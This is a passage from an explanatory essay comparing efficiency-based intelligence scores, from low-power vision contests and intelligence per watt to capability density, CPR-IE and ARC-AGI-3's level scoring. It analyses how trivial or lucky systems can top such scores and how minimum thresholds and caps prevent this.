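| 2017 | 24.8% | 2.082 | 0.119 |
| 2018, standard hardware | 39.0% | 1.540 | 0.253 |
| 2018, any hardware | 18.3% | 0.412 | 0.445 |

The first two champions found hardly anything. The winner of the main ImageNet contest in 2017, which had no limit on time or energy, reached 73.1%. But the ratio didn't always favor poor systems. The 2017 champion used 2.6 times as much energy as the previous champion but was seven times as accurate, so it scored higher.

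In the 2018 event that allowed any hardware, a runner-up reached 37.5% accuracy, twice the winner's, but used 2.3 times the energy. The winning team, from the Korean institute ETRI and its partner KPST, had studied the scoring formula and concluded that energy mattered most. The team also entered a more accurate version of its system, which came second.

In the team's tests, shrinking the images from 224 to 160 pixels across lowered accuracy by about a quarter. At first this saved only 16% of the energy, so the score fell from 0.207 to 0.184. After the team tuned the rest of the system, it saved 34% and raised the score from 0.317 to 0.361. The tuning had probably cut energy use that didn't depend much on image size. With less of this fixed overhead, a smaller and less accurate version scored best, as in the blind search example.

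A program like the goldfish one could not have won this contest. To get an answer right, an entry had to name the object and draw a box around it that overlapped the true box by at least half. Every entry also had to power a computer while it downloaded the images, so its energy use couldn't fall to almost nothing.

The organizers later added a minimum standard. In 2021 they disqualified any entry worse than a sample solution they had published (Hu, Jiao and colleagues, 2023, *Evolution of Winning Solutions in the 2021 Low-Power Computer Vision Challenge*). The task was to track balls thrown between people, and the sample solution's accuracy was 23%. The two leading teams reached 79% and 83% and almost tied on the ratio, at 8.57 and 8.56. They were far above the minimum because the right changes gained a lot of accuracy for very little energy. For example, the second-placed team's last three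 entries raised its accuracy considerably with almost no effect on energy use.

The minimum mattered much more in 2023. *Results of Low Power Computer Vision Challenge (LPCVC) 2023* (Chen, Boardley and colleagues, 2024) describes a task in which entries labeled every pixel in drone photographs of disaster areas. The score was accuracy divided by time per image, and entries had to match the sample solution on both.

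| Team | Accuracy | Time per image (milliseconds) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelTC | 51.2% | 6.8 | 75.6 |
| AidgetRock | 55.4% | 15.1 | 36.7 |
| ENOT | 60.1% | 67.0 | 9.0 |
| Sample solution | 50.1% | 108.1 | 4.6 |

ModelTC won by making its network as fast as possible while keeping its accuracy just above the minimum. Without a faster network, ENOT would have needed an accuracy of over 500% to match ModelTC's score. The organizers gave ENOT a separate award for accuracy.

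The incentive to stay near the threshold is much stronger here than it was with supercomputers. But the minimum accuracy kept the entries useful. When AidgetRock cut layers from its network, the accuracy fell below the minimum, and the team had to find a better way to train it.

A 2024 design contest combined a minimum accuracy with Wong's exponent. Under the rules published by PKU SEC Lab, an entry's score is the number of images it processes per second multiplied by the square of its F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. Entries need an F1 of at least 0.25. An entry at that minimum has to run nine times as fast as one with an F1 of 0.75 to match its score, whereas without the squaring it would have to run only three times as fast. The squaring makes staying near the minimum less attractive, but a fast enough entry could still win there.

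The 2018 image recognition challenge also had an event with a fixed budget, in which teams had an average of 30 milliseconds to classify each image on a Google phone. The score was the share of all images that an entry classified correctly in the time allowed, so a program that gave every image the same label would have come last. According to Alyamkin and colleagues, the winner took 28 milliseconds per image in a validation test and got 64.7% right.

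By 2025 the contest no longer ranked entries by accuracy divided by time, at least in its first event. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Low-power Computer Vision Challenge* reports that the winner achieved 97% accuracy in 1,961 microseconds, while the organizers' baseline achieved 69% in 419 microseconds. Dividing accuracy by time would have given the baseline a score 3.3 times the winner's.

### Intelligence per watt

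*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) revives the plain ratio for language models. It divides a model's average accuracy by the average power its processor draws while answering. The researchers wanted to know how many of the questions people now send to data centers could be handled by a laptop or desktop computer. They used about a million questions, half of them from real chatbot conversations. For the chatbot questions, an answer counts as correct if an AI judge rates it at least as good as a much larger model's.

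The table shows the best local model and processor for each year. The power figures follow from dividing accuracy by the score.

| Year | Model and processor | Accuracy | Power (watts) | Accuracy per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B on Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | about 293 | 0.00079 |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B on RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | about 271 | 0.00180 |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B on Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | about 171 | 0.00418 |

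Intelligence per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years, as accuracy rose 3.1-fold and power fell by a factor of 1.7. Each year's system was more accurate than the last and drew less power, so Yudkowsky's partial ordering would rank the three systems the same way. The ratio also estimates the size of the improvement.

The ratio also works well for comparing processors that run the same model. Nvidia's B200, a data-center chip, delivers 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as the M4 Max. Accuracy is the same on both, so the difference comes entirely from power use.

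The definition has no minimum accuracy, however. MMLU Pro, one of the tests the researchers used, offers ten possible answers to each question, so a program that always chooses the first should get about 10% right. On a small chip that drew a tenth of a watt, it would score 1 per watt. GPT-OSS-120B gets 80.4% right on the same test. If it also draws about 171 watts there, it scores 0.0047 per watt, less than 1/200 of the simple program's score.

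Dividing by power also leaves out the time an answer takes. Halving the voltage of the idealized chip from the previous section cuts its power to an eighth. The model gives the same answers at half the speed, and its accuracy per watt rises eightfold. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report accuracy per joule, which takes time into account, but slowing the chip would still improve that fourfold. Accuracy per joule rose 18-fold, compared with 5.3-fold for accuracy per watt, because newer processors are faster and also use less power.

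For practical decisions, the researchers instead simulated a system that sends each question to a small local model if that model can answer it, and otherwise to a large one in a data center. Choosing correctly 80% of the time cut energy use by 64% compared with sending everything to the large model. Misrouted questions went to the large model, so answer quality stayed the same. This method avoids the problems above because it compares the energy used for equally good answers, so nobody has to decide how much accuracy justifies an extra watt.

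### The thermodynamic version

The watts-per-intelligence measure of Perrier is the same kind of ratio turned upside down, so lower scores are better. Intelligence here is a weighted sum of performance on a list of tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. Perrier then works out how low the score could go, in four steps:

1. By Landauer's principle, a law of physics, erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 joules of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. That is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.
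2. A system that must erase N bits in a time τ therefore draws at least N × k × T × ln 2 ÷ τ watts. Real hardware draws F times as much, where F is its overhead.
3. Perrier assumes that intelligence is at most proportional to the number of erasures, or α × N, on the grounds that planning involves merging and overwriting memories.
4. Dividing power by intelligence cancels N, so the score can't be lower than F × k × T × ln 2 ÷ (α × τ).

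Since N cancels, the limit is the same for a tiny system as for a huge one with the same overhead and α. But a system reaches the limit only if its intelligence grows in full proportion to its erasures. If returns diminish, a larger system falls further short of the limit, so the smaller one scores better. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how generally the link between intelligence and erasure holds.

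The score, where lower is better, sets no minimum performance. Suppose there are a thousand equally weighted tasks. A thermostat that does one of them on a thousandth of a watt scores 1 watt per unit of intelligence, while an agent that does them all on a kilowatt scores 1,000. Only a system that fails every task is sure to come last. Perrier's example avoids the problem by running one algorithm on three kinds of hardware, which keeps intelligence roughly constant.

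### Capability density

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, start from the same aim as information density but change the numerator. They ask how large a standard model would have to be to perform as well as the one they are testing:

capability density = parameters a reference model would need ÷ actual parameters

A model with 3.5 billion parameters has a density of 2 if a reference model needs 7 billion to match its performance. A 14-billion-parameter model with the same performance would have a density of 0.5.

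To find the numerator, the researchers trained a family of small models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and measured how their prediction error fell with size and training data. They then used stronger models to fit an S-shaped curve relating prediction error to test scores. With both results, they could work backward from a model's test score to its prediction error, and from that error to the size a reference model would need to match it if trained on a trillion tokens.

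This solves two problems with dividing accuracy by parameters. A larger model only has to improve as much as a larger reference model would, rather than in proportion to its size, which is impossible when a model that is already more than 50% accurate doubles in size. Reference models also have a density of 1 at every size, so using more parameters with the same design and training brings no advantage, and capability density does well on the brute-force test.

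Density doesn't automatically favor small models. Developers often shrink a model by removing parts of it or by training a smaller one to imitate it. Of the shrunken models that Xiao and colleagues tested, only Gemma-2-9B had a higher density than the model it was made from.

A program that always gives the same answer usually gets a density of zero, because the S-shaped curve levels off at the score expected from guessing, where the matching reference model has no parameters. But if the program scores even slightly above guessing, its density can be very high. Suppose C is the right answer to 26% of the questions on a test with four choices. If a reference model needs 10 million parameters to get 26%, a one-parameter program that always answers C has a density of 10 million, compared with about 3 for the best models in the study.

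Even without a trick like this, a tiny model can outrank a much more capable one. A reference model with 5 million parameters has a density of 1 by definition, although most of the small models in the study did no better than guessing. Llama-1, which Meta released in 2023 in versions with up to 65 billion parameters, has a density below 0.1. Capability density therefore fails the thermostat test. Most earlier open models couldn't achieve meaningful scores on the tests, so Xiao and colleagues started their comparison with Llama-1, which works as an informal minimum and avoids the problem in practice.

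The researchers describe density as a measure of training quality, not total capability, and point out that Llama-3.1-405B was one of the best open models of its time without being the densest. Their main finding was that the highest density among 29 open models had doubled about every 3.3 months since early 2023. A later version covered 51 models up to April 2025 and found a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

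That rate depends on what the tests measure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) asked models 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure, such as the year a minor institution was founded. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store each one. If density had doubled every 3.5 months on these questions too, models of a given size would have gained about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models, the actual gain was 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero.

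Li's result shows that a model can become much denser on one kind of task and hardly any denser on another, so a single density figure depends on the mix of questions. Li presents the result as a falsification of the densing law, but the law was about tests of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, where small models may well have improved at the claimed rate.

Li's results also raise the question of which parameters to count in the denominator. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge of rare facts better than the number used per token. Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who were interested in power and speed, counted only the parameters used per token, so GPT-OSS-120B, which has 120 billion in total, fell within their study's limit of 20 billion.

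## Logarithms of resources: the CPR-IE index and blind search

A score that divides by parameters, watts or operations penalizes systems in proportion to the resources they use. Going from a thousand operations to a trillion makes the penalty a billion times larger, but the base-2 logarithm of the operations rises only from about 10 to about 40. A penalty based on the logarithm therefore penalizes large systems much less, and several scores from 2025 and 2026 use one.

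### One bit per doubling

In blind search, each doubling of the number of draws adds about one bit of optimization. A logarithmic penalty is therefore natural, because subtracting one bit per doubling cancels the gain.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) derives the same logarithmic measure of resources from a few requirements. An agent draws random points until one lands in a target. If the target takes up a share p of the possibilities, this takes 1/p draws on average. The measure should depend only on p, be lower for larger targets, and add up when the agent narrows the possibilities in stages. Suppose the agent narrows them to an eighth, and then to a quarter of what is left. The two stages take 8 and 4 draws on average, while reaching the final target in one stage takes 32, so draws multiply. Only a logarithm turns this multiplication into addition, and in base 2 it gives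 3 + 2 = 5 bits.

We can either divide the bits achieved by this charge or subtract the charge from them:

log ratio = O ÷ log₂ R

log difference = O − log₂ R

| System | Bits (O) | log₂ R | Log ratio | Log difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 5 | 10.0 | 0.50 | about −5 |
| Mind A | 40 | 39.9 | 1.00 | about 0 |
| Blind search | about 40 | 39.9 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Mind B | 80 | 40.9 | 1.96 | about 39 |

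Both forms rank the four systems sensibly, with the thermostat last and mind B first. Mind A gets no credit for doing what blind search could have done with the same number of operations. After the first few draws, blind search can't improve either score by drawing more.

The log difference, O − log₂ R, ranks systems by how many blind draws each operation replaces. Matching a result worth O bits takes about 2^O blind draws, so each of a system's R operations replaces 2^O ÷ R draws, and the log difference is the logarithm of that number. The number is about 600 billion for mind B and 0.032 for the thermostat. This is still division by resources, but the numerator is the rarity of the result, 2^O, instead of the logarithm of its rarity, O.

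The log ratio is less robust than the log difference. If each draw takes 1,000 operations, a blind search's log ratio rises from 0.75 with a trillion operations to 0.88 with a trillion trillion, so drawing more again raises the score. The log difference is about −10 in both cases.

### Copies, hints and units

Both forms fail badly when a system's bits come from many separate tasks, or from one task that it can solve piece by piece.

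| System | Bits (O) | log₂ R | Log ratio | Log difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million thermostats in a million rooms | 5 million | 29.9 | about 167,000 | about 5 million |
| Blind search in a million rooms, 32 draws each | 5 million | 24.9 | about 200,000 | about 5 million |
| Alternating-digits program | 9,999,999 | 23.3 | about 430,000 | about 10 million |

Five thermostats in separate rooms are enough to score higher than mind B on the log ratio, and eleven are enough on the log difference.

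In the second row, blind search scores far above break-even, although the index is supposed to put it at break-even. The index's resource term assumes that the search has to hit the whole target at once, so the numbers of draws needed for each part multiply. With a million rooms, the search can check each room separately, so those numbers only add up. Similarly, a tester that reports the first mistake in an alternating string lets a program settle one digit at a time.

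We can fix how the log difference treats copies by scoring each task separately, subtracting the log of that task's resources. Each thermostat then scores −5, and a million of them score −5 million. Copies of mind B would still add 39 bits each, so we would also have to average over the tasks. Neither change helps with the alternating program, which has only one task.

The log ratio also depends on the unit. If we count operations in hundreds, the thermostat uses 10 units and scores 1.51, ahead of mind A's 1.20. If we count them in thousands, the thermostat uses one unit, and its score is undefined because the logarithm of one is zero. Changing the unit doesn't affect the ranking by log difference, because it adds the same amount to every score (about 10 bits if we count in thousands).

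### Program length plus the logarithm of time

The practice of counting each doubling of resources as one bit is much older than these scores. In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, first published in 1984, the computer scientist Leonid Levin (2026) defines the complexity of an object as the length of a program that prints it plus the logarithm of the program's running time, using the program that makes this sum smallest.

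This rate comes from searching through programs. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible programs, so a search can give each program half as much time as one that is one bit shorter. A k-bit program that needs t steps then finishes after about 2ᵏ × t steps of the whole search, and the base-2 logarithm of that is k + log₂ t. Levin points out that searching in this order solves any problem with quickly checkable answers as fast as the best method for it, up to a constant factor. That factor can be very large, around 10⁴⁶ for a 152-bit program.

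Using Levin's cost to measure achievement would remove much of the alternating program's advantage. The Levin cost of its string is at most 175 bits, 152 for the program and 23 for the ten million steps. Unlike program length alone, this measure is higher for answers that take a long time to compute. If the shortest route through a set of cities takes at least a trillion trillion steps to find, the time adds about 80 bits. Subtracting log₂ R then removes those 80 bits from the score of a system that found the route by brute force.

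Schaul and colleagues use the same formula to choose environments for their test. An environment that takes twice as long to run appears half as often, just as if its description were one bit longer.

*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) defines a task's difficulty as the smallest sum of program length and log₂ steps among the programs that reach a required standard. In one task, an agent has to compare the number of dots on two panels. A program can do this without counting the dots, by checking how many random points on each panel land on one. It gets 57.5% of the comparisons right with one point per panel, 74.6% with ten, 85.0% with fifty and 86.8% with a hundred. If only program length mattered, the program might as well use millions of points. Because the logarithm of the steps counts too, it should use about as few as will meet the standard, which is 80% in many studies. The logarithm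 is only used to compare programs that meet the standard.

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) consider tasks where a solver can check its answers, so it could always succeed eventually by trying everything. Learning from past data can't make such a solver more accurate, but can make it faster. Their main theorem equates the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up with the amount of information that the data and the solution share. Ten bits of shared information can make a solver about a thousand times as fast.

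Achille and Soatto also warn that a model with unlimited computing power could become a "savant" that solves everything by brute force and learns nothing. To prevent this, they recommend measuring intelligent behavior by the success rate per unit of time or computing. This measure is again a plain ratio, so it favors hyperactive agents.

### Amoebas and flatworms

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a version of the log difference for living things. (This Levin is the biologist Michael Levin.) Their measure of intelligence is

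K = log₁₀ (cost of a blind search ÷ cost of the organism's search)

A score of 0 means the organism does no better than chance, and each additional point, or about 3.3 bits, means it is ten times as efficient.

The first example is an amoeba that follows a chemical trail to food ten cell lengths away. The amoeba takes about 100 seconds, while random movement would take 15,000 to 20,000, so K is about 2.2.

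The other example is a flatworm that loses its head when researchers put it in barium chloride, then grows a new one that tolerates the chemical. About 2,700 of its genes change activity. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right change in ten of these, which leaves about 5.6×10²⁷ possible sets of ten. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one set every 30 hours, testing them all would take about 6×10²⁷ seconds. The worm takes 37 days, or 3.2 million seconds. K is therefore about 21, or about 70 bits, well above mind B's 39.

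Most of that score comes from the assumption about ten genes. With five genes, K would be about 9, and with twenty it would be about 44. If one gene were enough, the stem cells could try every possibility in 30 hours, and the worm would score below zero. The calculation also assumes that a partly correct change brings no benefit. If partly correct changes helped, the worm could improve one gene at a time, as in the alternating-digits task.

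Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is "only as good as the null model", meaning the blind search they compare the organism with. They argue that researchers who use the formula must at least state their assumptions. That is useful, but a flatworm's K and an amoeba's K are comparable only if researchers choose both blind searches in the same way.

### Accuracy minus the logarithm of tokens

For language models, Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, subtract a logarithmic charge from accuracy:

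OckScore = accuracy − 10 × ln(T/10,000 + 1)

Accuracy is a percentage, and T is the average number of tokens a model writes per question. Doubling the tokens lowers the score by at most 6.9 points, and by less for short answers.

GPT-5.5 at medium effort had the highest score, 82.2, with 86.0% accuracy from 4,692 tokens. At the highest effort setting, its accuracy rose to 90.0%, but it used 13,271 tokens and scored 81.6. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was about as accurate as GPT-5.4 at medium effort (82.5% and 82.0%), but it generated 26 times as many tokens and scored 60.1, compared with 79.2 for GPT-5.4.

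Du and colleagues wanted any correct answer to count for more than any wrong one, however long the correct answer was. The formula doesn't guarantee this. Qwen3.5-9B answered 21.5% of the questions correctly, using an average of 116,222 tokens, and scored −3.9. A program that always returned a blank answer would score 0 and rank above Qwen.

The two constants also matter. Du and colleagues chose them partly so that "short but dumb" models would not score well. They then checked the formula against 22 pairs of models whose order they expected in advance, and it ranked 19 of them as expected. They also showed that modest changes to the multiplier of 10 have little effect on the overall ranking. They describe the 10,000 as setting only the scale of the scores. That would be true without the added 1, but with it, raising the 10,000 to 100,000 would put the highest effort setting first, by 88.8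 to 85.5.

### The index before CPR-IE

Xiantao Jiang (2026), in *QuIDE*, proposed an "Intelligence Index" for neural networks that store their parameters with reduced precision. Using fewer bits per parameter makes a network smaller but can damage its accuracy. The index, published in May 2026, is

I = C × P ÷ log₂(T + 1)

Here C is how many times smaller the network has become, P is its accuracy and T is the time it takes in milliseconds. Adding 1 keeps the logarithm above zero for any positive time.

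| Llama-3-8B version | Accuracy | C | T | Index | Index with a 60% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 66.6% | 1 | 30 | 13.45 | 1.33 |
| 8-bit | 66.0% | 2 | 33 | 25.93 | 2.36 |
| 4-bit | 63.0% | 4 | 24 | 54.31 | 2.58 |
| 3-bit | 55.0% | 5.33 | 20 | 66.71 | 0 |
| 2-bit | 35.0% | 8 | 15 | 70.00 | 0 |

The 2-bit version scored highest even though its accuracy had collapsed. The test has four choices per question, so guessing would get 25%. Jiang therefore added a variant of the index that subtracts a minimum from the accuracy and gives zero to any network below that minimum. The 4-bit version comes first with a minimum of 60%, but the 3-bit version would come first with a minimum of 25%.

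Adding 1 doesn't make the index independent of the unit used. On one image classification task, an 8-bit network scored 0.82 and a 16-bit version scored 0.58, although the 16-bit network was faster, at 8.9 milliseconds against 23.3. If we measure the same times in seconds, the 16-bit network scores higher, at 149 against 114.

### CPR-IE and its axioms

Jiang (2026), in *CPR-IE*, replaced this index in September with a more general one. The initials stand for Compression–Prediction–Resource Intelligence Efficiency:

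I = C^α × P^β ÷ [1 + ln(1 + T/T₀)]^γ

- C is compression, a reference description length divided by the system's own.
- P is prediction, e^(−loss/τ), where the loss measures how wrong the system's predictions are and τ sets the scale.
- T is the amount of a resource the system uses, such as time or energy, and T₀ is a reference amount in the same unit.
- α, β and γ are positive exponents that set how much each part matters.

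Jiang derives this formula from six axioms. The logarithm comes from one about how burdens add up. If x is T/T₀, every increase that multiplies 1 + x by the same factor must add the same burden. Going from zero to T₀ doubles 1 + x, going from T₀ to 3T₀ doubles it again, and so does going from 3T₀ to 7T₀. All three steps must therefore add equally to the burden B:

B(x + y + xy) = B(x) + B(y), because 1 + x + y + xy = (1 + x)(1 + y)

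The proof has three steps:

1. As a function of 1 + x, the burden turns multiplication into addition, like the cost of hitting a target in blind search.
2. Writing 1 + x as e^z gives a function H with H(z + w) = H(z) + H(w). The only functions of this kind that always rise are straight lines through the origin, so B(x) = k × ln(1 + x).
3. Another axiom sets the slope of B at zero to 1, so k is 1.

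The exponents come from an axiom about ratios, which requires that doubling C multiply the score by the same factor whatever the values of C, P and T. If one doubling multiplies the score by 1.5, two must multiply it by 2.25. The only continuous functions that behave this way are powers. The same reasoning applies to P and to the denominator. The remaining axioms make the score rise with C and P, fall with resources, and equal 1 when C, P and the denominator are all 1.

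Jiang admits that this can look circular, since the axiom about burdens contains the logarithm "almost by definition", but replies that stating the assumption openly lets people test it. The assumption fails for many ordinary costs. Someone who rents computing at a fixed hourly price pays as much for the thousandth hour as for the first, whereas under a logarithmic burden each hour adds less than the one before. The logarithm describes the value of extra draws to a blind search better than it describes their cost.

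### The reference amount

The two 1s in the denominator prevent the division by zero that the thermostat caused. When T is zero, the inner 1 makes the logarithm zero, and the outer 1 makes the denominator 1. Changing the unit doesn't affect the denominator, because T and T₀ change by the same factor.

Changing T₀ alone can reorder the systems, as Jiang notes. We can see this by using bits in place of C × P in the running example, with γ equal to 1:

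| T₀ in operations | Thermostat | Mind A | Mind B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.40 | 2.73 |
| 10,000 | 4.57 | 2.06 | 3.98 |
| 10¹² | 5.00 | 23.6 | 38.1 |

As T₀ increases, the thermostat ranks last, then first, then last again. The penalty for using resources is close to zero well below T₀ and grows with each doubling well above it. With a T₀ of 10,000, the thermostat gets almost no penalty, while the minds are penalized for more than 26 doublings. Jiang treats a change in T₀ as a change in the test, so everyone has to agree on T₀ before comparing scores.

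The paper's worked example shows the effect of the exponents. It uses a T₀ of 1 and three invented systems:

| System | C | P | T | All exponents 1 | α = 2 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.36 | 9.45 | 2.36 |
| b | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.36 | 2.36 | 9.45 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.53 | 3.07 | 3.07 |

Systems a and b tie unless compression or prediction is given more weight. System c comes last when the exponents are equal because it uses four times the resources, but it moves up to second in both other cases. Jiang proves that changing the exponents can reorder two systems only if each beats the other on some measure. If one system is at least as good on all three measures and better on one, it always scores higher, which agrees with Yudkowsky's partial ordering.

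### Leftover code and minimum standards

In the earlier index, C counted only the network's size, so a tiny, useless network could score well. CPR-IE also counts the leftover code, which is the information needed to correct the system's wrong predictions.

Suppose the task is to predict a million binary digits, which take a million bits to write down without a model. A good model takes up 200,000 bits and needs another 300,000 bits of corrections. A useless model takes up 100 bits but gives every digit even odds, so it needs a full million bits of corrections. If we counted only the models, C would be 5 for the good model and 10,000 for the useless one. When we count the corrections too, C is 2 for the good model and just under 1 for the useless one.

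This takes away the useless model's advantage in compression, but that model can still score higher by using few resources. If τ is 1 and we measure the loss in natural-log units, P is about 0.81 for the good model and 0.5 for the useless one. With all exponents at 1, the good model scores 1.62 before accounting for resources, and the useless one scores 0.50. If the useless model uses almost no resources, it scores higher once the good model uses more than about 8.5 times T₀.

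Jiang therefore recommends applying hard limits first, such as a minimum P and a maximum T, and scoring only the systems that meet them. A minimum P of 0.6 would exclude the useless model here. For several tasks, Jiang suggests a weighted geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. The weights add up to 1, so repeating the same task in a million rooms wouldn't raise the thermostat's score.

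CPR-IE compares how efficiently systems do a specified job under agreed conditions. Jiang does not offer it as a measure of intelligence, despite the word "intelligence" in its name. Measuring how capable the systems are requires other tests.

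## ARC-AGI-3: an efficiency score that counts only completed levels

Jiang recommends a minimum standard but leaves each user to set it. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, includes one in its score. AI agents play unfamiliar puzzle games, and their efficiency counts only on the levels they finish. The score divides by the number of moves an agent makes in the game, not by the computing it does between moves.

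### Priors, experience and a skill threshold

The benchmark grew out of a definition of intelligence by the AI researcher François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or enough training data. A person has to learn to play chess well, which takes general ability, but a chess program may have learned nothing, in which case the intelligence belongs to the researchers who wrote it. Yudkowsky instead judged by results, and considered Deep Blue a more powerful optimizer than Kasparov.

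Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

- θ is the skill threshold, the level of performance that counts as having learned the task, and ω is the value we place on reaching it.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of experience with the task, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system up to the threshold.
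- GD is generalization difficulty, the share of the solution that a learner can't get just by fitting its training examples.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contained from the start.
- E is experience, the relevant new information the system receives while learning.

Chollet measures GD, P and E relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose that program is 1,000 bits long. Two learners each start with 200 bits of relevant knowledge. The first needs 300 more from practice, so its P + E is 0.5, while the second needs 600 more, so its P + E is 0.8. If GD is 0.6 and both ω and θ are 1, the first learner scores 1.2 and the second 0.75.

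A thermostat scores poorly on this formula. Its designers built in the whole solution to temperature control, so P is 1, and it can score at most 1 on that task. With a thousand equally weighted tasks, its average is at most 0.001, while a learner that scored 1.2 on every task would average 1.2. Goertzel's measure also averages over goals, but it still ranked the thermostat first because it divided by operations. Chollet's formula divides by information instead, and counts built-in information as much as learned information.

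The denominator can still be small enough to rank a lucky guesser above a system that learns. If the shortest solution is 7 bits long, a random guess is right about once in 128 tries. Suppose a guesser has a thousandth of the relevant information and GD is 1. Its score is 1/128 divided by 0.001, or about 7.8, compared with 1 for a system that reliably learns the whole solution. The threshold gives no credit for failed guesses, but the rare successes are enough to put the guesser ahead. The problem is much smaller for longer solutions, since a guess at a 40-bit solution succeeds about once in a trillion tries.

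The formula leaves out computation. Chollet discusses the efficient use of computation, time and energy as separate qualities one might want to measure. The formula is also impractical, because there is no general way to calculate the length of the shortest solution. ARC-AGI-3 replaces these quantities with something a tester can count.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games, 110 of them private. Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and offers up to seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The game changes only when the player acts, so thinking slowly is not a disadvantage.

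The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. The foundation modeled it on a measure for navigating robots that combines reaching the destination with taking a short path. The calculation has seven steps:

1. A level that the agent doesn't finish scores zero.
2. For a finished level, the tester divides the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the agent needed.
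3. If the result is above 1.15, the tester reduces it to 1.15.
4. The tester squares it to get the level score.
5. The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on.
6. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent finished.
7. The total score is the average over all games.

If a person needs 10 actions for a level and an agent needs 100, the agent's efficiency is 0.1 and its level score is 1%.

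Suppose an agent finishes the first of five levels in a fifth of the human's actions and then stops. Step 3 caps its efficiency of 5 at 1.15, which is squared to give a level score of 1.3225. The weights add up to 15, so the weighted average is 1.3225/15, or 8.8%. The agent has finished only 1/15 of the game by weight, so step 6 lowers this to 6.7%. Without steps 3 and 6, the agent would score 25/15, or 167%, while a player who matched the human on all five levels would score 100%.

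The paper uses a five-level game as its example, but its design rules call for at least six levels, and the 25 public games have between six and ten. The first level is worth 4.8% of the score in a six-level game and 1.8% in a ten-level one.

The paper's formula and its description differ on the bonus for beating humans. The formula allows a maximum level score of 1.15 squared, or about 1.32, but the text gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, in its November 2026 version, also caps the level score at 1.15. If an agent beats the human by a wide margin on the first four of five levels but takes twice as many actions as the human on the last, it scores 96.5% by the formula and 85% by the description.

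The original scoring had no bonus, so this agent would have scored 75%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the bonus was added because players who easily beat the human standard on every level but one could not make up for the poor level and reach 100%.

### What each rule prevents

Most of these steps are remedies for failures that have already appeared in other scores.

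| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Zero for unfinished levels | Scoring well by doing very little at very low cost |
| Dividing by the agent's actions | Succeeding by trying everything in the game |
| Limit of 1.15 | One tiny denominator outweighing every other result |
| Squaring | Substantial credit for wasteful solutions |
| Heavier weights for later levels | Profiting from luck on easy opening levels |
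| Cap set by levels finished | Making up for unfinished levels with speed on early ones |
| Averaging over games | Raising the score by playing more games or running copies |

The first rule is an entry threshold, like the Green500's minimum speed, but it applies to each level separately, so qualifying on one level doesn't earn an agent credit on the others. A program that always presses the same key uses almost no resources but scores close to zero, so ARC-AGI-3 passes the thermostat test.

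The limit of 1.15 reduces the effect of shortcuts on the score. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of a level that takes people 20 actions and that an AI finishes in 2 by exploiting a flaw. Without the limit, the AI's efficiency of 10 on that level would far outweigh its results on the rest of the game.

Scoring each level separately also keeps long levels from dominating the result. In one public game, people need fewer than five actions for level 1 and about 50 for level 6. If the tester added up all the actions in the game, a 10% loss of efficiency on level 6 would add more actions than people need for all of level 1.

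Squaring cuts the credit for taking twice as many actions as a human from 50% to 25%. It can't change which of two agents ranks higher on a single level, but it can change which has the higher average across levels. Suppose a steady agent always needs 1.5 times the human's actions, while an uneven agent matches the human on half of the levels by weight and needs four times as many actions on the rest. Without squaring, the steady agent leads by 67% to 62.5%. With squaring, the uneven agent leads by 53% to 44%. Squaring can therefore rank an agent that is excellent on some levels and wasteful on others above one that is consistently a little slow.

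### Keeping luck out

A score based on finished levels works only if blind search can't finish them. To test this, the foundation ran programs that acted at random on every game. A game passed one check if such a program finished no levels in up to 50,000 steps, and another if it finished no level after the first in a million steps.

The developers also mapped the games as networks of states connected by actions, which let them calculate or bound a random player's chance of winning. They aimed for no more than 1 in 10,000 per level. Some opening levels are easier because they serve as tutorials. In the public game ls20, a random player has a 1 in 355 chance of finishing the first level. That level is worth 1/28 of the game's score, so finishing it by chance adds at most about 0.01 percentage points to the player's expected score.

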